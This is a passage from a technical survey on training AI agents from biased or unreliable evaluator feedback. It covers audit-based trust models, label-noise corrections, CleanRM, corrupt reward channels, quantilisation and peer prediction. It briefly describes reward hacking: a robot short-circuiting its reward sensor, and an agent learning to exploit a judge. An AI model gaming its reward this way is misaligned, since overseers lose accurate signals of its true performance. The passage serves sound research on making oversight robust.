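The audit-fidelity assumption becomes less plausible as the agent improves. An evaluator who gives every action 1.0 has a large bias wherever some action is poor, so the correct mark is usually 0. But an audit tests only the action the agent chose, and a good action returns z = 1, which agrees with the evaluator's score.

At the start, an agent that picks at random among five actions chooses the best one 20% of the time. If z is 1 only for the best action, this evaluator fails 80% of audits and the marks are informative. Once the agent chooses the best action more than half the time, most of the marks are wrong. When it chooses the best action 95% of the time, 95% of the marks are wrong, and the trust model learns to trust the evaluator again. Successful learning therefore violates the assumption that the marks are right more than half the time in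 every context.

Honest evaluators can fail the same audits. If the best available action is worth 0.6, an honest evaluator scores it 0.6 while the audit returns 1. Ghasemi and Crowley do not define how close a score must be to z to count as agreeing, and under a strict rule the honest evaluator fails while the yes-man passes.

The damage depends on the rest of the panel. In the simulated panel of ten, audits of good actions still catch the three inverters, which give a low score to an action worth 0.9. If the agent then trusted the two honest evaluators and the five yes-men equally, a true gap of 0.3 between two actions would shrink to about 0.09, but the better action would still score higher. Yes-men alone would slow the agent down without misleading it. An evaluator that approved of good answers and flattering ones, but not of other poor answers, would be more dangerous, because it would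 regain trust in the same way and could then reverse a ranking.

A developer could audit some actions the agent did not choose. This is easy for a language model, since an auditor can check a response that no user sees. Audits could also return the true reward instead of a yes or no. A score of 1.0 for an action worth 0.8 would then be off by 0.2 and fail at a tolerance of 0.05.

### How many audits are necessary

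Ghasemi and Crowley say their upper bound matches a lower bound on the number of audits any algorithm needs. The lower bound comes from the same pair of worlds as their impossibility theorem. If the disputed contexts make up a share μ of rounds, an audit falls on one of them every 1/(p_aud × μ) rounds on average, so the agent needs at least on the order of that many rounds to tell the worlds apart.

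This number does not depend on T. In this construction, a single audit of a disputed action is enough to tell which world is real. With a 5% audit rate and a tenth of contexts in dispute, that audit comes after 200 rounds on average, about 20 of which are disputed. An agent that guessed in those 20 rounds and lost 0.15 each time would lose about 3 in total. The first term of the upper bound is much larger, at about 6,500 for T = 100,000 and 65,000 for T = 10 million. Halving the audit rate doubles the lower bound but raises the first term of the upper bound by only 41%.

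The result therefore shows that an agent in those two worlds needs some audits, but not that its regret must grow with √(T / p_aud). Proving that lower bound would require a harder family of worlds, in which the agent had to locate an unknown boundary from unreliable audits.

The upper bound may be too pessimistic. An earlier version of the paper notes that if a perfect trust rule exists and its labels contain no errors, the number of mistakes can grow with log T instead of √T. Results for classification with bounded label noise suggest a similar improvement under the realizability and audit-fidelity assumptions. With uncertainty weighting and this faster rate, the total for 10 million rounds would be about 200,000, again without constants, compared with 283,000 for audits alone. The evaluators' feedback would then provably help over long runs, provided the marks stayed reliable as the agent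 improved.

### Results in simulation

In the simulation with this panel, where each context had 20 features, the true regret of CESA-LinUCB levelled off near 100. A variant that explores by Thompson sampling, which uses random draws from the agent's current beliefs to pick actions, reached about 750.

The trust scores partly explain the result. The honest evaluators received 60–80% of the total trust and the yes-men about 15%, so the yes-men did not regain trust in this simulation. The inverters received a share close to the yes-men's. Ghasemi and Crowley attribute this to the inverters often being in the half of the context space where they lie. But inverters are truthful in the other half, and a method that had learned the boundary would trust them there. Separate trust scores for the two halves would show whether it had. The combined scores don't rule out that the method may have learned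 only to trust the honest pair everywhere, which a single weight per evaluator could also have achieved.

When fewer than 1% of rounds were audited, regret was high and varied widely between runs. Regret fell sharply as the audit rate rose to 5%, but further increases, even to 100%, brought almost no benefit. Ghasemi and Crowley call this a phase transition and infer that auditing one interaction in 20 is enough.

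That percentage probably depends on the length of the run. The tests with different numbers of features lasted 5,000 rounds. If the audit-rate tests were equally long, a 1% rate gave about 50 audits and a 5% rate about 250. Each trust model has about 20 weights to learn, so 50 audits is very few and 250 may be adequate. Over a million rounds, a 0.1% rate would supply 1,000 audits. A problem with thousands of features would need many more than 250.

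In the tests with 10 to 100 features, final regret grew in proportion to the number of features. This agrees with the d√T term but is only a weak test of the theorem. For 5,000 rounds, 20 features and a 5% audit rate, the bound is about 2,900 even without its constants, which is almost 30 times the agent's actual regret.

Ghasemi and Crowley don't report two comparisons that would show more clearly what their method contributes. An agent that learned only from the audits would show whether the evaluators' feedback helped, and an oracle that already knew whom to trust would show how much regret came from having to learn this. With five actions and 20 features, the agent has 100 reward weights to learn, so an audit-only agent might learn a fair amount from 250 audits.

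All of these experiments use synthetic data. The inverters switch between truth and lies at a flat boundary, which a linear trust model can represent, and the boundary never moves. The audits are also unbiased. In the earlier paper, regret still grew more slowly than the number of rounds when random noise was added to the audits, but random noise averages out, and the error of an auditor who shared the evaluators' taste for flattery would not. If the auditor valued a flattering response at 0.9 instead of 0.5, Epistemic Source Alignment with η = 0.5 would cut each honest evaluator's weight by 18% relative to the biased ones every time it audited such a response.

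## Correcting biased labels with a small verified sample

Trust models use audits to estimate which evaluators are reliable. A developer with a million labels and a few hundred verified answers can also use those answers to estimate the errors in the labels and correct them directly. How well this works depends on which topics the verified answers cover, because answers about arithmetic can't be used to estimate errors on politics.

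### A short list of possible answers

When half or more of the data may be corrupted, no method can always recover the truth from it. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) therefore set an easier goal, list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns a short list of answers and at least one must be accurate to within a stated error. They assume that a fraction α of the data points come from the distribution of interest and assume nothing about the rest, which an adversary may have chosen.

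Suppose 100 evaluators score one response, and the developer knows only that at least 20 are honest and that honest scores lie close together. If 25 scores are near 0.3, 30 are near 0.6 and 45 are near 0.9, any of the three groups could be the honest one. The median is near 0.6, which may be wrong, but the list 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 must contain the truth. Each entry needs at least 20 scores near it, so the list has at most five entries. In general, if at least a fraction α of evaluators are honest, the list's length is of order 1/α.

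The developer can then use a little verified data to choose from the list. In the semi-verified model of Charikar and colleagues, the developer also has k data points known to come from the right distribution. With m candidates, k needs to be only of order log m, because each verified point reduces the chance that a given wrong candidate fits better than the right one. Doubling the length of the list therefore requires only a fixed number of additional verified points. In the earlier example with two equal blocs of evaluators, the list for the tax question is "yes" and "no", and one reliable audit is enough to choose between them.

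Short lists can be inaccurate when the answer has many dimensions. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study this for the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Earlier algorithms return a list of order 1/α whose best entry may be off by about √log(1/α). To guarantee an error of at most ε, Chen and colleagues prove that the list must have about

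L = exp(constant × log²(1/α) / ε²)

entries, regardless of the number of dimensions. With α = 0.2, ε = 0.5 and a constant of 1, L is about 32,000. Choosing among them takes on the order of log L / ε² verified points, or about 40. To reach the same accuracy in 1,000 dimensions from verified points alone, a developer would need about 4,000. But the algorithm's requirement for untrusted data grows exponentially with L, so for now this is a result about what is possible and not a practical method.

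The verified points must come from the same context as the labels being corrected. *A Data Prism* (2017) gives the example of a large medical database that doesn't record whether patients have a certain genetic mutation. Data on a few people known to carry the mutation can make the database informative about carriers, provided that carriers are not a minuscule share of it. Similarly, a few verified answers to political questions, but not to arithmetic problems, could help a developer find the reliable political feedback in a large mixed data set.

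### Correction by error rates

If the feedback is a yes-or-no label, a developer can correct it with two numbers. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and g the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Acceptance is a label of 1 and rejection a label of 0. The average label is f for a wrong answer and 1 − g for a correct one, so

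average label = f + (1 − f − g) × true label.

Solving for the true label gives the correction:

corrected label = (label − f) / (1 − f − g).

With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, an acceptance becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejection becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The evaluator accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so the corrected labels for correct answers average 1. It accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time, so the corrected labels for wrong answers average 0. These averages equal the true labels, although no individual corrected label is exactly 0 or 1.

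The correction makes the labels noisier. It divides by J, the index that determines the direction of learning from a faulty checker, and so multiplies the variance of the labels by 1/J². At J = 0.1 the variance grows 100-fold, and at J = 0 the formula divides by zero.

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted this correction from earlier work on classification to reinforcement learning. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still converges to the best policy with corrected rewards and needs at most about 1/J² times as much data. On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of another standard algorithm by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. The analysis assumes that the error rates are the same in every state. If the developer does not know the rates, the method estimates them by aggregating repeated rewards,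 much as Dawid and Skene's method does. It has the same weakness when most of the repeated rewards share an error.

### Appeals against a faulty checker

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the formula above, which they call the backward correction, to language models that learn mathematics. They also propose a forward correction, which needs only g. The forward correction multiplies the update by g for an accepted answer and by g − 1 for a rejected one, so the average multiplier is zero for correct answers and −J for wrong ones. Training then makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

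To estimate g, Cai and colleagues use an appeals step. A rule-based checker compares the model's final answer with the reference answer and sometimes rejects a correct one because of its format. A small language model, TinyV, rechecks a random 10% of the rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 15 of the 60 that it rechecks. That implies about 150 false rejections in all, so

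g = 150 / (150 + 400) = 27%.

A running average smooths this estimate during training. The calculation assumes that TinyV is right and that every answer the checker accepted is correct. TinyV can also make mistakes, so the appeals step measures disagreement between two checkers and is not a true audit.

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt, averaged across six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals only" means that successful appeals changed the reward, with no correction for g.

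| Model | Rule-based checker | TinyV as the judge | Appeals only | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts per problem, the full method was ahead for two models and behind for the other two. Appeals alone lowered first-attempt accuracy for three of the four models. This would be surprising if TinyV had overturned only false rejections, so it probably accepted some wrong answers too. The estimates of g are therefore probably too high.

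It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the correction. When the error rates are constant and J is positive, uncorrected labels already push the policy in the right direction on average. GRPO's standardisation of rewards within each group of answers cancels the correction almost exactly. Cai and colleagues point this out and replace the standardisation with a fixed scale in the corrected runs. The comparisons do not include an uncorrected run with the same fixed scale, which would show whether the gain comes from the correction or from the change of scale.

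Cai and colleagues also tested artificial errors that depended on the format of the answer. The false-positive rate was 0.2 throughout, and the false-negative rate was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. Average accuracy was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training on uncorrected labels, and 31.2% and 31.9% after training with the two corrections. This is a useful test of uneven noise, but J was 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for the others, so the checker was more likely to accept correct answers than incorrect ones in every format.

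### A ranking reversed in one context

Applying the same correction to every context cannot fix the labels in a context where J is negative. The earlier evaluator, for example, accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones on nine tenths of prompts, but 20% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones on the remaining tenth, which are political. If the model is equally accurate on both groups, the pooled error rates are f = g = 0.17, and the correction is (label − 0.17) / 0.66.

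| Answer | Average label | After the pooled correction | After a correction for its own context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, other topics | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Wrong, other topics | 0.1 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Correct, politics | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Wrong, politics | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 |

The pooled correction applies the same increasing linear function to every label, so it never changes which answer scores higher. On political prompts, it widens wrong answers' false lead from 0.6 to 0.91. The right correction there is (label − 0.8) / (−0.6), which slopes downwards. Cai and colleagues' implementation requires a positive denominator, so it cannot produce this correction.

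Detecting a weak reversal takes far more audits than detecting a strong one. If a developer verifies ten correct and ten wrong political answers and the true value of J is −0.6, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, so the true value is more than three standard errors below zero. If J were −0.1, the developer would need about 400 audits in that context for the true value to be two standard errors below zero.

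### Subtracting a judge's average error

Error rates describe yes-or-no labels. For scores on a scale, there is a simpler correction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. The developer averages a judge's scores over a large number of responses, then subtracts the judge's average error on the audited ones:

estimate = (mean score on all responses) − (mean of score − truth on audited responses).

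If the judge's mean score is 0.80 and its scores are too high by an average of 0.12 on 200 audited responses, the estimated true mean reward is 0.68. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the audited responses are chosen at random.

The corrected estimate's precision depends on how much the judge's errors vary. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error from the 200 audits is 0.4/√200, or 0.028. With many thousands of scored responses, sampling error in the judge's average score adds almost nothing. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the true mean is between 0.62 and 0.74.

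The judge's scores help only if its errors vary less than the true rewards do. Suppose every true reward is 0 or 1 and the mean is 0.68, which gives a standard deviation of 0.47. Using the judge then makes 200 audits as precise as about 270 audits alone. If the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 200 audits would be as precise as nearly 1,100 alone. If its errors varied more than the true rewards, using its scores would make the estimate less precise than the audits alone, unless the developer gave the scores less weight.

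Correcting the average error can leave large errors in particular contexts. Suppose the judge overrates responses by 0.08 on nine tenths of prompts and by 0.48 on the remaining tenth, for an average of 0.12. Subtracting 0.12 everywhere leaves scores 0.36 too high on that tenth and 0.04 too low on the rest. If 20 of the 200 audits fall in that tenth, the developer can estimate a separate correction for it, with a standard error of 0.4/√20, or 0.089. This estimate is precise enough to reveal an error of 0.48 but not to measure an error of 0.1.

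Training requires still more audits than estimating an average, because the agent has to compare actions. If ten of the 20 audits are of accurate responses and ten are of flattering ones, the difference between the two corrected means has a standard error of about 0.18, so a true gap of 0.3 would appear with the wrong sign about 5% of the time. The audited responses must also come from the current policy. If the agent learns to exploit the judge, and the judge's average error grows from 0.12 to 0.30, a correction based on old audits leaves the estimate 0.18 too high.

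### CleanRM

Instead of dividing the data into contexts by hand, a developer could train a model to predict the error rates for each response. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for reward models that learn from yes-or-no labels on single responses, such as likes. Their method uses a large set of noisy labels and a small set of clean ones:

1. A neural network reads each prompt and response in the noisy set and predicts two error rates, g(x) for good responses marked bad and f(x) for bad responses marked good.
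2. The method corrects each noisy label with the usual formula and that response's own rates.
3. It matches the corrected examples with the clean ones at the lowest total cost, a technique called optimal transport. A match is cheap if the two responses are similar in content and their labels are close.
4. It adjusts the network to lower this cost, then trains the reward model with a loss that uses the estimated rates.

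For example, if clean labels mark most flattering political answers as bad but noisy labels mark most of them as good, the network can lower the loss by raising f(x) for those answers.

Pan and colleagues used three public data sets: HelpSteer (rated for helpfulness), UltraFeedback (scored by GPT-4 for overall quality) and PKU-SafeRLHF (rated for the severity of harm). They turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels and called these clean, although the labels contain whatever biases the original raters had. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, at rates that varied with another reward model's prediction for each response. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

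| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on noisy labels | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM, best without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, best other method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest R² of the 22 methods on every data set, though it did not have the lowest mean absolute error on any of them. The most relevant comparison here is with a single error rate, which shows a clear benefit from letting the rates vary. Qwen3-8B also scored higher for safety on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, when it learned from a reward model trained with CleanRM (0.794) than from one trained with TrainRef (0.749) or one trained in the ordinary way on noisy labels (0.665).

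No baseline was trained on the clean labels alone. On HelpSteer, the clean 5% is roughly 1,800 labels, and all the methods started from a language model already trained as a reward model. Such a model might do well with 1,800 clean labels and no noisy ones, so the results do not show how much the noisy labels added.

The theory has a more serious gap. Pan and colleagues prove that the loss is right on average if the error rates are right, and offer a second proof that the estimated rates approach the true ones. The second proof uses the average corrected label of truly good responses, but the method cannot compute this average because the noisy set does not identify which responses are truly good.

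For example, suppose half of a group of similar responses are good, and good and bad responses are each mislabelled 20% of the time. Half the noisy labels are then positive, as are half the clean ones. With both error rates set to zero, the noisy labels already match the clean ones perfectly. With the true rates, the corrected labels are 1.33 and −0.33, which match less well, so matching favours the wrong estimate. It can detect errors that change the share of positive labels among similar responses, but not errors that cancel out.

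Both proofs assume that the two error rates sum to less than 1 for every response, and the second also requires clean labels of both kinds near each response. The reversed political context, where f and g are both 0.8, is outside these conditions. CleanRM might still repair it if the network can distinguish accurate answers from flattering ones and has clean examples of each. It could then estimate g = 0.8 and f = 0 for accurate answers, which would correct their average label from 0.2 to 1. For flattering answers, it could estimate f = 0.8 and g = 0, which would correct their average label from 0.8 to 0. Pan and colleagues do not test a reversed context or one without clean labels.

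### How to divide audits among contexts

All these corrections depend on which prompts the developer chooses for a limited number of audits. Suppose there are 20 equally common topics, and feedback has narrowed each to two possible rankings. That leaves 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Twenty perfect audits can identify the correct combination if the developer audits one prompt from each topic, but 20 audits of randomly chosen prompts would miss about seven topics on average.

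The best way to divide audits between topics depends on what the developer wants to know. For example, a developer might have 200 audits to check a judge that scores arithmetic and politics prompts. Arithmetic makes up 90% of the prompts, and the judge's error on it has a standard deviation of 0.1. Politics makes up the other 10%, and the error there has a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Audits of arithmetic and politics | Standard error, arithmetic | Standard error, politics | Standard error, overall mean |
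|---|---|---|---|
| 180 and 20, in proportion to prompts | 0.007 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| 138 and 62, best for the overall mean | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.009 |
| 100 and 100, equal | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

The second row follows a standard survey-sampling rule that divides the sample in proportion to each group's share of prompts times its standard deviation. Dividing the sample equally is almost as good for the overall mean, and it more than halves the error on politics compared with dividing by share of prompts alone. When some contexts are audited more heavily than others, the developer must weight each context's average error by its share of prompts, or the heavily audited contexts will distort the overall estimate.

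The aim of training is to avoid choosing a worse action, so precision is useful only where it could change a ranking. A sensible plan is to audit a few responses in every context first, then use the remaining audits where evaluators disagree, or where the ranking is still uncertain and a mistake would have serious consequences.

A small number of initial audits can rule out a badly biased context. If an evaluator were wrong on half the answers about some topic, it would pass ten random audits only about once in 1,000 times. If it were wrong on a fifth, it would pass all ten about once in nine times. Ten passes are therefore good evidence that the evaluator is right more often than not on that topic, but weak evidence that it has no bias.

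Random audits can easily miss rare contexts: a topic that makes up 0.5% of prompts has a 37% chance of receiving none of 200 audits. Any correction for that topic then has to be estimated from other contexts, either as an overall average or through a model such as CleanRM's network, and the data can't be used to check whether it is right. If judges overrate responses by 0.1 on every audited topic and by 0.48 on an unaudited one, subtracting 0.1 from the unaudited topic's ratings leaves an error of 0.38.

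The developer can at least calculate an upper bound on the loss. If unaudited topics make up 2% of prompts and the worst answer there is 0.3 below the best in true reward, the agent can lose at most 600 over 100,000 rounds. A cautious developer could also leave feedback on those topics out of training. The policy's behaviour there would then stay roughly the same, unless training on other topics changed it.

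## Recovering the objective without verified answers

For some questions, developers have no verified answers to use in an audit. Feedback alone may not identify the true reward, so any method for these questions must assume something about the evaluators or the reward. Bias that depends on the context can violate every assumption researchers have tried, though some withstand it better than others.

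### Feedback from another state

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies errors that depend on the state the agent is in. In one example, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then returns the maximum reward. The model, a corrupt-reward decision process, adds a corruption function C_s to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem:

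observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s).

In the shower, C_s turns every reward into 1. Where the sensor works, it leaves the reward unchanged.

If any corruption function is possible, no agent can do well. Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem: every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof applies the two-world argument to a reward function R and its mirror image 1 − R, which can produce the same observations. For example, if the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes, the reward for cakes may be the false one.

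Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough to ensure that the agent finds a state with high true reward. Suppose there are ten states with true rewards between 0.1 and 1, and at most two are corrupt. After visiting them all, the agent stays in the state with the highest observed reward. The same observations could come from a world in which that state is worth 0.1 and the state with the lowest observed reward is worth 1. In that world the agent loses 0.9 on every step after it settles. The result also applies to a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones.

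These agents fail because they can observe a state's reward only while they are in that state. With decoupled feedback, an agent in one state can also learn about the reward in another, and any corruption depends on the state the agent is in when it receives the information. For example, suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there.

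| Type of feedback | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own state only | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | The same | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both states were corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or by taking a majority vote over observations from more than 2q states. Average regret per step then goes to zero, but the theorem's bound on the learning time is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps for an environment with 100 states, four actions and an expected journey of at most ten steps between any two states.

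Decoupling can help when evaluators' bias comes from the situation where they give feedback. A user whom a chatbot has flattered for an hour may overrate its next answer, but a rater who sees only the question and the answer has not been flattered. It does not help when the bias depends on the topic. If eight people would misjudge the tax question wherever they were asked, a majority vote needs at least nine others who would judge it correctly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors by human supervisors probably need different assumptions from sensor errors.

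### Choosing at random among good actions

Everitt and colleagues also study quantilisation, which limits the damage from corrupt states without identifying them. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

Suppose ten of 100 states have a true reward of 0.9 or more, and one other state has a true reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1. An agent that maximises observed reward may settle on that last state. With δ = 0.9, a quantilising agent picks it one time in 11, so its expected true reward is at least about 0.82.

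The guarantee requires good states to be common: for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states must have a true reward of δ or more. With N states, of which at most q are corrupt, setting δ = 1 − √(q/N) guarantees an expected reward of at least

(1 − √(q/N))².

The lower bound on the quantilising agent's average true reward is 0.81 when one state in 100 is corrupt, but only 0.14 when 40 are. In Everitt and colleagues' small gridworld experiments, ordinary Q-learning collected high observed reward but little true reward. The quantilising agent collected less observed reward but much more true reward.

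A language model could apply the same idea by choosing at random among its highest-scoring responses to a prompt. This would help if one strange response in 100 fooled the evaluator. But if the evaluator overrated every flattering response on political prompts, and 40 of the 100 responses were flattering, most of the top scores could be false. Corrupt responses must therefore be rare within each context, not just across all prompts.

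### Annotators with different expertise

Two models from 2010 replace Dawid and Skene's fixed error rates with accuracy that depends on the example. Yan and colleagues estimate each annotator's accuracy from the example's features, using a formula like the one for trust scores in CESA-LinUCB. Their algorithm learns the formula's weights and a classifier for the true labels together, without audits. Welinder and colleagues represent each image as a point in an abstract space and assume that each annotator divides that space into two labels in their own way, with some noise. Their model can reveal groups of annotators with different skills.

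Either approach can describe someone who is accurate on arithmetic and inaccurate on politics. However, votes alone may not show who is accurate. Suppose five annotators answer yes-or-no political questions, and their errors are independent. Two explanations fit their votes equally well:

| Explanation | Accuracy of annotators 1–3 | Accuracy of annotators 4–5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
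| A | 20% | 80% | As in reality |
| B | 80% | 20% | All reversed |

Each pattern of votes is equally probable under both explanations, so further votes can't distinguish them. An algorithm that starts from the majority answer will usually settle on B. A Bayesian algorithm relies on its prior, the probability it assigns to each level of annotator accuracy before using the votes. If the prior for an accuracy of p is proportional to p⁷(1 − p), which has a mean of 80%, B is 4,096 times as probable as A.

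A developer who knows that annotators 4 and 5 are economists could give them a more favourable prior and recover A. A restrictive model might also rule out B if it cannot represent a reversal on politics that leaves arithmetic unchanged. Without such information, the method needs most annotators to be right in each region, or a minority accurate enough to outweigh the others under the prior.

### Choosing which teacher to ask

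Other methods choose which evaluator to ask. These papers call evaluators teachers and usually add a rationality parameter β to the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, where it multiplies the difference between the two rewards. A higher β means a more reliable teacher.

If the better response scores 0.3 higher than the other, a teacher with β = 10 chooses it 95% of the time and one with β = 1 chooses it 57% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is random.

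*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the agent knows every teacher's β in advance. The most rational teacher still isn't always the most useful. A teacher with β = 100 almost always picks the better response, whether its reward is higher by 0.1 or 0.5, so its choices show which response is better but not by how much. A teacher with β = 2 picks the better response 55% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

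*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) also allows teachers to differ in expertise and cost. The agent decides when to ask for feedback and which teacher to ask, and must balance learning about rewards against acting on what it has learned. The paper's selection algorithms outperformed the baselines in proof-of-concept applications.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each teacher a separate β for each category of prompts. The method chooses the prompt and the teacher together, so it could send economics questions to an economist and medical ones to a doctor. But it focuses on the case where every β is known. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) describes the harder and more realistic case, where β varies with the query and the agent must discover how. In that case, agreement between teachers leaves the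 same ambiguity as the one between explanations A and B.

The model also limits which errors a method can find. If β cannot be negative, the method can treat a teacher as ignorant but not as systematically wrong. Suppose a teacher prefers a flattering response 80% of the time although it is worth 0.3 less than the accurate one. This requires β = −4.6, and a method that allows only positive values will assign the flattering response a higher reward. Allowing negative values doesn't settle which response is better, because reversing the signs of both β and the difference in reward gives the same probabilities.

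### Preferences and human error

Perhaps the simplest explanation of people's behaviour would reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that it would not. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, where the planner is the procedure, including any biases, that turns a person's preferences into actions. If a rater always chooses flattering answers, several pairs fit:

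- The rater values flattery and chooses perfectly.
- The rater values accuracy and always makes the worst choice.
- The rater values nothing and follows a fixed habit.

Measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The argument is then short:

1. Any correct pair generates the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
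2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more lines define a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that maximises it.
3. This pair, in which the person never makes a mistake, is therefore almost as simple as any pair can be. A few lines also suffice for the perverse planner and the fixed habit.
4. A true account of the person must also specify which actions are mistakes, and so is probably longer.

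The last step is a plausible but unproven claim about people. However, the first three steps alone show that developers cannot rely on simplicity to rule out these false explanations. Developers have to add an assumption about which choices express preferences and which are errors.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated people with various biases in gridworlds and trained a neural network to imitate their planning. In one version, they learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in other tasks. In another, they had no known rewards and started by assuming that people plan nearly optimally.

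Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network lost more accuracy than this gained. The approach also assumes that a person plans the same way across tasks. If a rater is biased only about politics, arithmetic tasks provide no information about that bias, and using political tasks with known rewards would amount to auditing the rater.

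### Surprisingly popular answers

Evaluators can sometimes supply the missing information if a developer asks them an extra question. In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then select the answer that is more popular than predicted.

For example, suppose a crowd votes on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is larger and better known, so 65% answer yes. If Philadelphia really were the capital, 90% would. Assume that voters know these two percentages, initially consider both possibilities equally likely, and treat their own opinion as evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the following predictions:

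| Voters | Share of the crowd | Predicted share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes | 65% | 80% |
| Answer no | 35% | 71% |
| Average | – | 76% |

Only 65% answered yes, fewer than predicted, so the method correctly chooses no. This works because every prediction is a weighted average of 65% and 90%, so the actual share is below the average prediction if the true answer is no and above it if the true answer is yes.

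The method can therefore recover the truth when most evaluators are wrong, even on a single topic. But the share of votes must depend on the truth, and evaluators must understand how. When two equal blocs disagree about a tax cut, half the votes are for yes whichever answer is true. If everyone knows this, they also predict 50%, so no answer is surprisingly popular.

Evaluators can also manipulate the result by misreporting their predictions. Suppose eight of ten evaluators choose a flattering answer, and the other two correctly predict that 80% will choose it. If the eight falsely report a prediction of 70%, the average prediction is 72%. The flattering answer is then more popular than predicted, so the method selects it.

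### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an evaluator for reports that help predict another evaluator's reports. Simple agreement would be a poor reward, because evaluators who approved of everything would always agree. One remedy is to measure how often two evaluators' reports match when they judge the same response, then subtract how often their reports match when they judge different responses. Suppose that half of the responses are good, half agree with the user's opinion, and these properties are unrelated.

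| Behaviour of two evaluators | Agreement on the same response | Agreement on different responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Right 80% of the time, independently | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Wrong 80% of the time, independently | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Approve if the response agrees with the user | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The subtraction removes the reward for approving of everything. But it doesn't distinguish accurate evaluators from those who report the opposite of the truth, and it gives the highest score to evaluators who all favor flattery. The user's opinion is easier to detect than the quality of the response, so evaluators can agree more reliably on whether a response flatters the user than on whether it is good.

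Two recent papers apply these ideas to language models. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses judges built from different base models and rewards each judge for how informative its reports are about the other judges' reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) also uses mutual predictability as a reward. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost through malicious fine-tuning, even though a model with only 0.135 billion parameters calculated the reward.

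Repairing one deceptive model is easier than correcting a bias that all the models share. Using different base models may reduce shared errors, but models trained on similar text or similar human ratings may still be biased toward the same wrong answers on a topic.

### Learning which labels to reverse

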